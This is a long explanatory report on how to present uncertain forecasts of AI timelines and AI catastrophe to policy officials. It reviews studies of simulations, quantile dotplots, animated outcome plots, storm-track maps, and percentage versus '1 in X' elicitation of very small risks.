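A simulation is more useful when she has a question the forecast does not answer directly. Suppose her rule is equally likely to take effect in 2029, 2030, 2031 or 2032, regardless of when the event happens. The rule then takes effect in an earlier year than the event in 58 of the 80 possible combinations, or about 73%. If she starts a year later, this falls to 54, or about 68%. She could find both answers by changing the starting date in a simulation, without asking the forecaster for a new report.

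But she would need many runs to notice a difference of five percentage points. If she ran each version 100 times, there would be about a one in five chance that the later start would look better. Using the same event dates for both versions would reduce this problem. The simulation could also display the exact percentages after she had seen some examples, so she wouldn't have to rely on her own count.

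In *Communicating forecasts*, Hogarth and Soyer (2015) observe that people estimate frequencies well when they get plentiful, unbiased feedback, and argue that forecasters can provide this feedback with a simulation. In their experiments, people with and without statistical training found simulations easy to use, preferred them to analytic descriptions, and made better inferences with them.

The preference matters because respondents in the economists' survey did not prefer the scatterplot, and a ministry is more likely to keep using a format that people both like and understand. However, the same two researchers proposed this method and ran these experiments, and the tasks had correct answers that followed from a known model. No one knows whether the model behind an AI forecast is right, so a reader can interpret the simulated outcomes perfectly and still be badly mistaken about what will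 happen.

Armstrong describes a regression that failed in this way. During the Second World War, the economist Milton Friedman used it to predict how long metal alloys would last in turbine engines. The model fitted the data well and its variables were statistically significant. It predicted that two new alloys would survive several hundred hours at high temperatures, but in laboratory tests one broke after about two hours and the other after about three. A simulation based on the model would probably have shown engineers one long-lasting alloy after another. They would have understood the model's predictions better, but this might only have made them more confident in a bad forecast.

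### Does simulated experience change investment decisions?

The experiments on inference asked people for answers that researchers could check, while investment studies look at what people do with the information. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) let students choose a financial product, draw simulated returns, and then choose again. They ran several versions at the University of Zurich with 535 students in total, including 105 in the main experiment.

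The five products all depended on the same stock market index. The safest paid a guaranteed 3.6% after a year. The riskiest followed the index, which had an average annual return of 8.2% and a standard deviation of 18%. The other three protected some or all of the money invested but gave the investor only part of any gain in the index. Before the first choice, students read about the average, the standard deviation, and the ranges that contained the return in 50, 90 and 95 out of 100 cases. They also saw examples and a diagram of how each product worked.

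The students then drew 30 annual returns for the index and 20 for each product, 130 draws in all. They had to request each draw themselves, because earlier research suggested that active exploration can have different effects from passive watching. Each student had the equivalent of 20 Swiss francs to invest, and the researchers paid out one of the two choices at random.

After the simulation, 51.4% of the students chose a different product. About 35% (37 students) chose a riskier one and 16% (17 students) a safer one, so the average choice became significantly riskier. However, the sample was small, and if three of the 37 had chosen a safer product instead, a simple test on the number of switches each way would no longer have found a significant difference. On average, the students did not regret their riskier decisions. Even those who said they were experienced with financial decisions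 took more risk. Bradbury and colleagues also report that students understood the products better and estimated probabilities more accurately.

This experiment tested whether drawing outcomes added anything to a fairly good written description. The first description already included counts out of 100, so the experiment did not compare a frequency format with a summary that had no frequencies. Most students also drew a representative sample. Returns below −20% should appear about 12 times in 130 draws, and three quarters of the students saw between 8 and 16.

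The researchers found no link between the returns a student had drawn and the product she then chose. If students were adjusting their beliefs to match their own draws, those with better luck might have taken more risk. But each student made 130 draws, so their returns may have been so similar that a link would have been hard to detect. Drawing returns may instead have mainly helped students understand how the products worked. Just before the simulation, they had also seen all five products side by side with the payoffs for three possible returns, which could have influenced the second choice. Bradbury and colleagues say their control experiments rule out other explanations for the main result.

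It is also hard to say whether the new choices were better. A riskier product may suit one student and not another, and Bradbury and colleagues admit there is no clear standard for the right amount of risk. They hoped to bring choices closer to what people wanted once they understood the risks. The lack of regret is consistent with their having succeeded but does not prove it.

In an earlier online experiment by Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), which Bradbury and colleagues describe, people who used a "risk tool" also took more risk, putting more money on average into a risky fund. The tool combined simulated draws with a chart of the full distribution of returns. Participants could stop drawing whenever they liked and did so after an average of 14.5 draws, so some probably missed the rarer outcomes at first. The computer then showed eight more draws and filled in the rest of the distribution.

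The Zurich experiment differed from the risk tool in ways that might have made its effect larger. Every student chose both before and after the simulation, so the researchers could detect changes that would be harder to see by comparing different groups. Choosing again may also have encouraged some students to change their minds. The students had to make 130 draws, many more than people made with the risk tool when they could stop at any time. The simulation also showed the students how the complicated rules of their products worked, so they had more to learn from it than someone dividing money between a safe fund and a risky one.

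But none of these features seems necessary. In the experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, participants chose only once, did not have to make a fixed number of draws and chose between ordinary funds, yet those with the risk tool still invested more in the risky fund.

People who take more risk don't necessarily understand it better. In Hogarth and Soyer's probability problems, a better answer is one that is closer to the truth. An investor's estimates can improve without changing how much risk she is willing to take. If she thought the chance of a loss was 40% and learns that it is 30%, she may still prefer the safe fund.

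Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose half of the investors overestimate a fund's risk and the other half underestimate it by the same amount. A perfect explanation would correct everyone without necessarily changing the average perceived risk or the average amount invested. Changes partly cancelled out in Zurich, where about half of the students changed products, but the share who moved to a riskier product exceeded the share who moved to a safer one by only 19 percentage points.

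A ministry that tries out a simulation of AI timelines should therefore test more than whether officials become more cautious. It could also ask them how likely the rule is to take effect before the event, and compare their answers with the forecast. The investment studies don't show which way the officials' decisions would move, because the Zurich students were sampling from an index that rose by 8.2% a year on average, and many of their draws showed gains that a safer product would have missed. Officials sampling from a forecast of AI catastrophe would see very different outcomes.

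## Do frequency-based charts lead to better estimates and better decisions?

A chart can show readers simulated outcomes so they don't have to run the simulation themselves. A quantile dotplot shows the outcomes all at once, and a hypothetical outcome plot animates them one after another. With a dotplot, readers can count dots instead of judging an area by eye, which the blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* describes as error-prone. With an animation, they can watch how often one uncertain quantity exceeds another instead of calculating it.

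### How do the two charts work?

Suppose that drafting the official's rule takes 48 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months and a normal distribution. (These numbers are invented.) A designer can turn this forecast into a dotplot in four steps:

1. Choose the number of dots. With 20 dots, each one represents a 5% chance.
2. Divide the probability into 20 equal slices and take the midpoint of each, which gives 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%.
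3. Find the drafting time that matches each of these probabilities. There is a 2.5% chance of finishing within 36.2 months, a 7.5% chance of finishing within 39.4 months, and a 97.5% chance of finishing within 59.8 months.
4. Put a dot at each of the 20 times and stack any dots that would overlap.

The last three dots fall at 54.9, 56.6 and 59.8 months. To find the chance that drafting takes more than 54 months, an official counts these three dots and gets 3 in 20, or 15%, close to the exact answer of 15.9%. To set a deadline with a 10% risk of missing it, she counts two dots from the right and places the deadline just before them, at about 56 months. Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, an interactive chart of bus arrival times, lets readers do this by dragging a line across the dots.

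People can tell how many objects are in a group of up to about four or five without counting them. Kay and colleagues think this is why small dotplots work. With 20 dots, few stacks are more than five dots high, and a reader who cares about an unlikely early or late outcome only has to look at a few dots near the edge.

In a hypothetical outcome plot of the same forecast, each frame shows one random drafting time. Even if a viewer remembers every frame, her estimate of the average will typically be off by the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of frames:

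Typical error after 36 frames = 6 / √36 = 1 month

At 400 milliseconds a frame, 36 frames take about 14 seconds. To halve the error, a viewer would have to watch four times as many frames, which would take almost a minute. An animation that repeats the same 20 evenly spaced outcomes avoids this error and loops in 8 seconds.

### Do people estimate probabilities more accurately?

The strongest result in favour of animation comes from questions about two or three quantities. Hullman and colleagues recruited 288 people online and assigned 96 each to animations, error bars or violin plots, which are shapes that are wider where outcomes are more likely. The charts showed the amounts of chemicals in vials of seawater. Participants answered questions about one chemical in four sets of data, then said how often chemical B exceeded chemical A in four more, and then how often B exceeded both A and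 C.

The table below gives the average size of their errors on the last five questions, in percentage points. The final column, which is not from the experiment, shows the error someone would make by always answering 50%.

| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B exceeds A | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| B exceeds A | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
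| B exceeds A | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| B exceeds A (amounts correlated) | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| B exceeds A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |

People who saw static charts made errors three to six times as large as the errors of people who saw animations. On most questions, the static-chart group would have done better to answer 50% every time. Many in that group said that B exceeded A less than half the time, although B had the higher average in every set of data. Hullman and colleagues suspect that many people had no idea how to make a good guess.

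The fourth row unfairly favors the animation, because it was the only chart that showed that A and B tended to rise and fall together. Someone who read the error bars perfectly and assumed that the two amounts were independent would have answered 59%, an error of 26 points. But participants' actual errors were more than twice as large, and participants also did much better with the animation in the rows where all three charts contained the necessary information.

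When the charts showed only one chemical, none was best for every question. When the amounts varied widely, people who watched the animation misjudged the average by 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars, which marked the average with a line. In most cases, people estimated the chance of exceeding a given level about equally well with all three charts. An animation would therefore add little to a simple timeline of when an AI capability will arrive, but it could help the official judge whether her rule will be ready before the capability arrives.

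Dotplots seem to help with a single quantity, though the effect is smaller. Kay and colleagues asked 541 people, most of whom already used a bus-tracking app, to estimate probabilities such as the chance that a bus would arrive within 10 minutes. Each person used a density plot, dotplots with 20 and 100 dots, and a stripe plot, which draws each of 50 equally likely outcomes as a thin line. When the true probability was 50%, the standard deviation of people's estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with 100 dots or a density plot, and 16 with stripes. People overestimated slightly with all four charts, by similar amounts.

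The stripe plot is also a frequency format, since readers can in principle count its lines, but it did worse than the density plot, which doesn't show separate outcomes. This suggests that dividing a forecast into outcomes helps only if people can count them easily. Even then, 20 dots reduced the standard deviation of readers' estimates by only about 2 percentage points compared with a density plot, a difference that is unlikely to change an official's decision.

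*MetaExplorer* (2023), a paper on a tool for combining study results, cites several experiments in which people drew better inferences from dotplots than from intervals. It also points out that charts like these can show only the uncertainty that someone has quantified.

Kay and colleagues gave participants a short tutorial before each chart, so their results may not apply to a dotplot in a briefing without a tutorial. *VizTA* (2025) presents a conversational interface meant to help people understand charts of distributions, which might be useful when nobody is available to explain a chart.

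### Do people make better decisions about the bus?

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether displays that are easier to read lead to better decisions. They analysed the choices of 408 people, who each used one type of display to make 40 decisions, for real money, about when to go to a bus stop. The ten displays were a single predicted time, three kinds of written statement, an interval, a density plot with or without an interval, dotplots with 20 or 50 dots, and a cumulative curve.

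By the last decision, people who saw the 50-dot chart made choices worth about 97% of the best possible average payoff, with a 95% interval from 95% to 98%. This was 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time, although the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points. Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation 4 points lower. By then, people had completed 39 rounds in which they saw when the bus arrived and what they had earned, so these results do not show how well someone decides when first using the chart.

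The cumulative curve did almost as well as the 50-dot chart, and better than the density plot and the interval, even though it has nothing to count. Its height at any minute showed the chance that the bus had not yet come, which is what someone deciding when to leave needs to know. Much of the benefit of the dots may therefore come from making the relevant probability easy to find. For an AI timeline, a similar curve would show the chance that the event has not happened by each year.

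Written statements had mixed results. Each gave the most likely arrival time and a time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. People who saw the 99% statement made choices about as good on average as those who saw a 20-dot chart, although the quality varied more. The 60% statement also worked fairly well, but people who saw the 85% statement did little better than those who saw no uncertainty information.

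Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may treat 85% as almost certain. They also think a single probability is less flexible, because the right amount of risk depends on what a person would lose by missing the bus. They see no reason to expect 60% or 99% to work better than 85% in other settings. A briefing that gives only "a 90% chance that the event happens after 2028" has the same limitation. It may suit an official who can accept a 10% risk, but one who can accept only 5% can't use it to decide when to act.

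### Is the best chart for estimates also the best for decisions?

In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman asked the same people for both estimates and decisions. Each of the 622 participants managed a fantasy sports team and could buy a new player for $1 million in game money. A win was worth $3.17 million, and the team had a 50% chance of winning without the player. Buying the player was worthwhile only if it raised that chance by more than 1 / 3.17, or 31.5 percentage points, to above 81.5%.

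Each person saw one of four types of chart (intervals, density plots, 20-dot charts or animations) that compared the team's likely scores with and without the player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to buy. Each person did this 32 times, not counting two attention checks, and half of the charts had the average score marked.

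All four charts led people to underestimate how much the player would help. Without marked averages, the typical error was 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with intervals. Dotplots were clearly best for estimates, but they did not always lead to the least biased decisions. When the possible scores were tightly grouped, decisions were least biased with density plots without averages and dotplots with averages. When the scores were widely spread, people bought the player too often with every chart, and decisions were least biased with density plots and intervals without averages.

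Kale and colleagues found a likely reason in participants' descriptions of their methods. Of the 442 people who gave a usable description, 62% said they looked at how far apart the two distributions were but did not mention how spread out each one was. For the same chance of winning, the gap on the chart was wider when scores varied more, so people who relied on the gap thought the player was more valuable. With widely spread scores and no averages marked, the typical participant was as likely as not to buy the player when the chance of winning was only about 72%. Marking the averages lowered that figure by another 2 percentage points.

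Animation was not reliably better than intervals, which is surprising because it was the only chart on which people could see directly how often the score with the player was higher. Hullman and colleagues had found a very large advantage for animation on a similar question. Animation viewers had fairly similar errors in the two experiments, at 9 to 13 points on their two-chemical questions and 14 points here, but the interval group's errors fell from at least 38 points to about 15. The two papers measure error slightly differently, but this suggests that animation's advantage shrank because static charts became less confusing, not because animations became less effective.

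Differences in the participants could help explain this. Kale and colleagues recruited 879 people and kept only those who passed two attention checks, in which the player either made no difference or almost certainly made one. This removed about a quarter of the sample, probably including many people who could not read the charts at all. Hullman and colleagues checked only that people could read a value off the axis. Animation may be most useful for readers who would otherwise not understand the chart, in which case it could help some officials a great deal and others hardly at all.

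*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* compared judgement and decision tasks using dotplots, density plots and probability bars, in either a sports or a humanitarian scenario. Only the title and the question differed between the two tasks. The first of its two experiments was inconclusive. In the second, people were more accurate when making decisions than when making judgements, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The effect was not large, but it is another reason not to use reading accuracy as a substitute for decision quality.

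*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that information about uncertainty helped people who used an AI system's predictions in tasks such as judging credit risk, whether or not it was shown as a dotplot. The researchers had expected dotplots to work better than a needle display, which showed only a uniform range, because the dots gave more detail about the shape of the distribution.

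Showing outcomes as counts can be a disadvantage if it draws attention to the wrong ones. In a 2021 experiment on retirement savings, Wesslen, Karduni and colleagues found that people earned higher expected returns with bar charts and intervals than with the other uncertainty charts tested. Some charts seemed to make people focus on possible short-term losses, which discouraged them from investments that would probably pay more over several decades. An official planning for a distant AI capability could similarly give too much weight to a few early dates that stand out on a chart.

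### What happens when the outcomes are storm tracks?

Weather forecasters face a similar choice when they map where a hurricane might go. A cone of uncertainty summarizes the forecast by connecting the same percentiles at each point in time, so it widens as uncertainty grows. Bhatt and colleagues contrast it with a spaghetti plot, which draws each prediction as its own line and lets readers judge uncertainty from how close together the lines are. The lines can come from one forecaster's model or from several forecasters who disagree.

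A 2017 study by Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr found that storm forecasts can mislead people whether they show a cone or a set of possible tracks. People often took the widening of the cone to mean that the storm was growing. With the tracks, they made this mistake less often and had a better idea of where the storm was likely to go. However, when they judged the danger to a particular place, they gave too much weight to whether a track passed through it.

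The tracks are only examples, so a town under one line may be in no more danger than a town between two lines. Readers could easily make the same error with an AI timeline. The earlier forecast of 20 futures has dates in 2041 and 2045 but none in between. If those dates are evenly spaced samples from a smooth forecast, the event could still happen in 2043. An official who wants the probability for a single year should not judge it by whether that year has a dot.

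Adding more outcomes fills the gaps but makes the outcomes harder to count. A designer could instead keep 20 dots and label them with ranges of years, so readers have less reason to focus on exact dates.

### How much could a perfect reader gain?

A result such as "97% of optimal" means little unless we know how well someone could do without the chart. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) propose comparing participants with an imaginary reader who always makes the best use of the information she has. Her score without the chart is the rational baseline, and her score with it is the rational benchmark. The difference is the most that anyone could gain on average from looking at the chart.

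In their example, a manager decides each night whether to salt a car park. She loses 100 points if it freezes and she has not salted, and 10 points if she salts and it does not freeze. There are four equally common kinds of night, with freezing risks of about 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% and 15.9%. If she knows only the average risk of 8%, her best policy is never to salt, and she loses an average of 7.96 points a night. If she reads each forecast perfectly, she salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses an average of 5.69 points. The forecasts can therefore save her at most 2.27 points a night on average, however good the chart is.

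The example also shows a way to measure how much of a chart's advantage comes from extra information. The average temperature is 5°C every night and only the spread changes, so a chart of the average alone can't improve even a perfect reader's decisions.

Wu and colleagues applied their method to the bus experiment. Someone who ignored the charts and always waited the same, well-chosen number of minutes before going to the stop would have earned 92.1%, 90.1% or 96.4% of the best possible payoff, depending on the scenario. Using the charts perfectly could raise a participant's payment by only about 2% to 7%, so participants had little financial reason to study them.

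The average baseline across the three scenarios is about 93%, so a chart can add at most about 7 points. This makes the 97% achieved with 50 dots less impressive but makes the difference between formats look more important. By this rough calculation, people with the 50-dot chart gained about 4 of the 7 points, while people who saw only a predicted time, at about 92%, gained nothing. The 50-dot chart's range of 95% to 98% corresponds to a gain of 2 to 5 points, so the size of the benefit is still quite uncertain.

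The method also helps explain why people did poorly with the 85% statement. A perfect reader would find this statement almost as useful as a full chart, losing less than 2% of the possible gain, but would lose 5% to 7% with the 99% statement. Real people did better with the 99% statement, so their trouble with the 85% statement must have come mostly from how they read or used it rather than from what it left out.

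For the sports experiment, Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways to lose money. Belief loss occurs when a person can't tell a good player from a mediocre one on the chart, and optimization loss occurs when she sees the difference but doesn't act on it correctly. Suppose someone answers 60% whenever the true chance is 80%, and 55% whenever it is 65%. Her estimates are wrong, but a researcher who knew this pattern could still use them to make good decisions, so she must have learned something from the chart.

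Wu and colleagues found that participants' estimates, once corrected in this way, contained much of the available information. Dotplots had the smallest belief loss and animations the largest, perhaps because few people watch an animation for long. Participants' purchases were also fairly close to the benchmark. People seem to have understood the charts better than their stated probabilities suggested.

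Part of the gap between people's estimates and their decisions in the experiment by Kale and colleagues may come from asking for a less useful number. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the new player, while their decision depended on how much the player raised the chance of winning. The two are mathematically linked in this experiment, but the chance of winning was easier to read from the charts. This weakens Kale and colleagues' suggestion that people might perceive a probability one way and weigh it differently when they act.

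Suppose a ministry tests formats for AI forecasts by giving officials ten forecasts and asking, for each one, whether to start drafting a rule. If starting now is the right choice for nine of them, an official who always says yes will score 90% whatever the format. A more informative test would include about as many forecasts that justify waiting as forecasts that justify starting now. It would also ask officials for the probability that determines the choice, such as the chance that the capability arrives before the rule is ready.

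## How does the format change the apparent size of a very small risk?

Most of the charts and simulations so far showed outcomes with probabilities of at least a few percent. Estimates of AI catastrophe can be well below 1%, and few people have an intuitive sense of how 0.3% differs from 0.003%. For risks this small, changing how a question is asked can make the answer hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

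### Two answers from the same people

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and tried to change each other's minds. In the institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. These forecasts are too old to represent current opinion but still useful for comparing formats.

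The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers later showed the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked the graduates to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

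| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. An official comparing the costs and benefits of an AI rule could easily support it on the first number and reject it on the second.

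The relative size of the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. This comparison is only rough, because medians don't have to add up the way one person's estimates do. Still, the graduates seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the total risk while having almost no idea how large the total was.

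### What made the estimates fall?

The researchers introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which of them lowered the estimates. Someone who thinks extinction is barely possible may write "1%" because it is the smallest whole percentage, but can easily add zeros when answering in the form "1 in X". The examples show people what a chance of 1 in 300,000 means, but they may also suggest that the researchers expect a tiny number. The graduates had also answered before, and some may have taken the second survey as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

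To separate these effects, a researcher could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds and show the examples to half of each group. If the odds format matters most, people using it should give lower estimates even without the examples. If the examples matter most, people answering in percentages should also give tiny estimates after learning that lightning kills about 0.0003% of people.

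Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained, which suggests that the examples had some influence. Karger thinks these people may have been badly calibrated or just wanted to convey that the risk was very low. If they meant "as unlikely as anything on your list", an analyst should not use their answer as a forecast in a cost-benefit calculation.

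The percentages have a similar problem. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities (2024), the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median was more than seven times the graduates' 2%, even though both surveys used percentages. The samples and wording differed, so the gap has several possible causes. People also disagree about what counts as a low percentage. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

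In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about its plans after the tournament, the institute offers another reason to distrust the first answers. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much more likely than it is. If so, asking the question is enough to inflate the estimate, which would explain why 2% was too high but would not show that 1 in 30 million was right.

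Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and he said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but researchers can test ways of asking like this by using rare events with good statistics. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment of this kind for the institute. With forecasts from a few hundred people, some ways of asking seemed to give more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up.

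Extinction has no comparable death statistics, so the results may not carry over. Karger suggests working up to questions about extinction in steps, for example by asking about the chance of dying from lightning 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the base rate.

### Are experts immune?

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament also gave percentages, and as of September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second method on them. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the announcement of the report, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect far smaller than the one on the graduates would still matter. Even a 100-fold reduction would lower the experts' median from 3% to 0.03%.

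Professionals in another field were sensitive to how researchers asked the question. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, had forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read summaries of real cases and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone after leaving hospital. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the response scale had more options at the low end. The effect persisted after instruction in making such judgements, and when researchers asked for frequencies instead of probabilities. These clinicians were judging a familiar kind of risk, which makes it harder to assume that AI experts would be unaffected.

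Small probabilities from practised forecasters can still contain real information. In an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman says that precise numbers improved forecasters' accuracy most when they described very small probabilities, and that the difference between 5% and 2% can matter a great deal for policy. An official should therefore not round every small forecast to zero. But researchers could score those forecasts against events, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

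Asking experts for frequencies doesn't always help them. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes how Dutch specialists had to estimate probabilities for cancer of the oesophagus. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the specialists found it very hard, if not impossible, to picture 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics. Forecasters asked to imagine 10,000 possible futures may have at least as much trouble.

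### Do counts make the same risk look larger?

All of this concerns asking people for their own estimates, and a comparison can have the opposite effect when they are shown a forecast. An example such as lightning may lead a person to lower her own estimate, but next to a forecast of 0.38% it would probably make the risk look large, since 0.38% is more than 1,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

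Slovic and colleagues also found that people perceived a much higher risk when told that a patient had a 2 in 10 chance of becoming violent than when told the chance was 20%. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than when they read that the patient was 20% likely to be. According to a secondhand summary by the software company Turtl, twice as many refused to discharge the patient when they read the 20 out of 100 version.

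The researchers think counts evoke more frightening images, because "20 out of 100" brings to mind 20 people committing violence, whereas "20%" describes one patient who will probably be harmless. If so, a vivid description of the violence should have a similar effect. An experiment on AI forecasts would therefore need to describe the catastrophe the same way in every format.

In these studies, clinicians gave lower average estimates on a frequency scale than on a probability scale, but a patient rated at 10 out of 100 seemed more dangerous than one rated at 10%. If forecasters and officials behave the same way, collecting forecasts as counts would lower the estimates, while publishing them as counts would make them more alarming.

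These effects occurred at risks of 10% and 20%, far above 0.38%, and in clinicians who had met violent patients. They may be weaker when the cases are imaginary futures. It is also unclear which group of clinicians made better decisions. Greater caution protects the public but keeps more harmless people in hospital, so perceiving more risk is not an improvement in itself.

Counts can also mislead because of ratio bias, the tendency to pay too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the total. In an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, people won money by drawing a red jelly bean, and many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans out of 100 to one with 1 out of 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt more red beans gave them a better chance. An official with the same bias would find "38 of 10,000 futures" more worrying than "0.38 of 100", although both mean 0.38%.

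The "1 in X" effect works in the opposite direction. Pighin and others found that people judge a risk to be larger when they read it as "1 in X" than as an equivalent ratio with bigger numbers, such as "1 in 250" instead of "4 in 1,000". A writer therefore can't predict an official's reaction just from the size of the first number. Perhaps "1 in 250" makes readers imagine a single victim, who could be them, but that explanation doesn't fit extinction well because extinction would kill everyone.

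The "1 in X" format can also confuse readers when a briefing compares two risks, because the smaller risk has the larger X. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. In this format, the tournament's medians would be about 1 in 263 for superforecasters and 1 in 33 for experts, and a hurried official could conclude that the superforecasters gave the higher risk. With a common denominator, the medians are 38 and 300 out of 10,000, which are much harder to put in the wrong order.

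The same review suggests that counts may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, because they avoid decimals. It also recommends giving both, as in "0.38%, or 38 out of 10,000". *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, Palo Alto University's summary of a 2019 study of jurors, similarly recommends that expert witnesses describe the risk of violence in several formats so that jurors don't overestimate it.

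*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews weather forecasting experiments in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than how well the presentation fitted the decision. In one study, by Joslyn and Nichols, people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. But weather forecasts usually concern familiar events with substantial probabilities, so these results are a weak guide to how someone would react to a 0.38% chance of extinction.

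### How do samples hide rare events?

Stating a small risk as a count can make it more alarming, but simulating it can make it seem negligible. Psychologists have studied this contrast using simple gambles. Some people read the possible payoffs and their probabilities before choosing, while others draw from each gamble as often as they like and then choose. Compared with people who read the descriptions, those who sample tend to choose as if rare outcomes matter less, a difference called the description-experience gap.

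In a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and others, people chose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about the options by drawing sample outcomes. The samplers typically made about 15 draws across the two options. Someone who drew seven times from the gamble had a 48% chance (0.9 to the seventh power) of never seeing the large loss, in which case the gamble appeared to carry no risk of loss.

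Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices differed between the description and experience conditions by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured the gap. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they made a median of only 20 draws per choice, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome.

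Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained in samples that closely matched the true probabilities. People therefore seem to give a rare event less weight when they see it in a sample than when they read its probability, at least in some choices. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it shrank substantially on one measure and almost vanished on the other. An official choosing between regulating AI and waiting has no safe option, so the 20-point figure may not apply to her, but she still can't give any weight to an outcome that her sample doesn't contain.

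For an event with probability p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent draws is:

P(no cases) = (1 − p)ⁿ

At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the chance of seeing no extinction in 100 draws is 0.9962 to the power of 100, or 68%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an official would need n large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9962) ≈ 787 draws

| Chance of extinction | No extinction in 20 draws | No extinction in 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing one |
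|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts) | 54% | 5% | 99 |
| 2% (graduates, percentages) | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 93% | 68% | 787 |
| 1 in 30 million (graduates, "1 in X") | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 90 million |

An official who stopped after 20 draws, the median in the meta-analysis, would probably see no extinction with either the experts' or the superforecasters' forecast. Even after 130 draws, the number students made in the Zurich investment experiment, she would have a 61% chance of seeing none if the forecast were 0.38%.

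Sampling is unbiased. If many officials each drew 100 futures, they would see an average of 0.38 extinctions, which matches the 0.38% forecast. But 68% of them would see none and might conclude that there was no risk, while 26% would see exactly one and might conclude that the risk was 1%, more than twice the forecast. The remaining 6% would see two or more. No official could get 0.38% from her own sample, because the share of extinctions in 100 draws is always a whole percentage.

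It also takes far fewer draws to see one extinction than to measure the risk. An official who wanted to estimate the risk with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points would need about 3,800 draws. A simulation can run that many instantly and report the total, but then she is reading a frequency rather than learning from experience.

### Can a chart show 0.38%?

An animation has the same problem as a simulation, and it also takes time to watch. At 400 milliseconds a frame, 787 frames take more than five minutes. A designer could remove the element of chance by using a fixed loop of 263 frames, one of which showed extinction. The loop would still last 1 minute 45 seconds, and a viewer who glanced away for half a second could miss the extinction frame.

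A dotplot avoids the wait, but a 20-dot chart built like the earlier one of drafting times shows no dot for any outcome with a probability below 2.5%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would not appear, while the experts' 3% would get one dot and look like 5%. Giving the superforecasters a dot too would exaggerate their forecast thirteenfold and make the two groups appear to agree.

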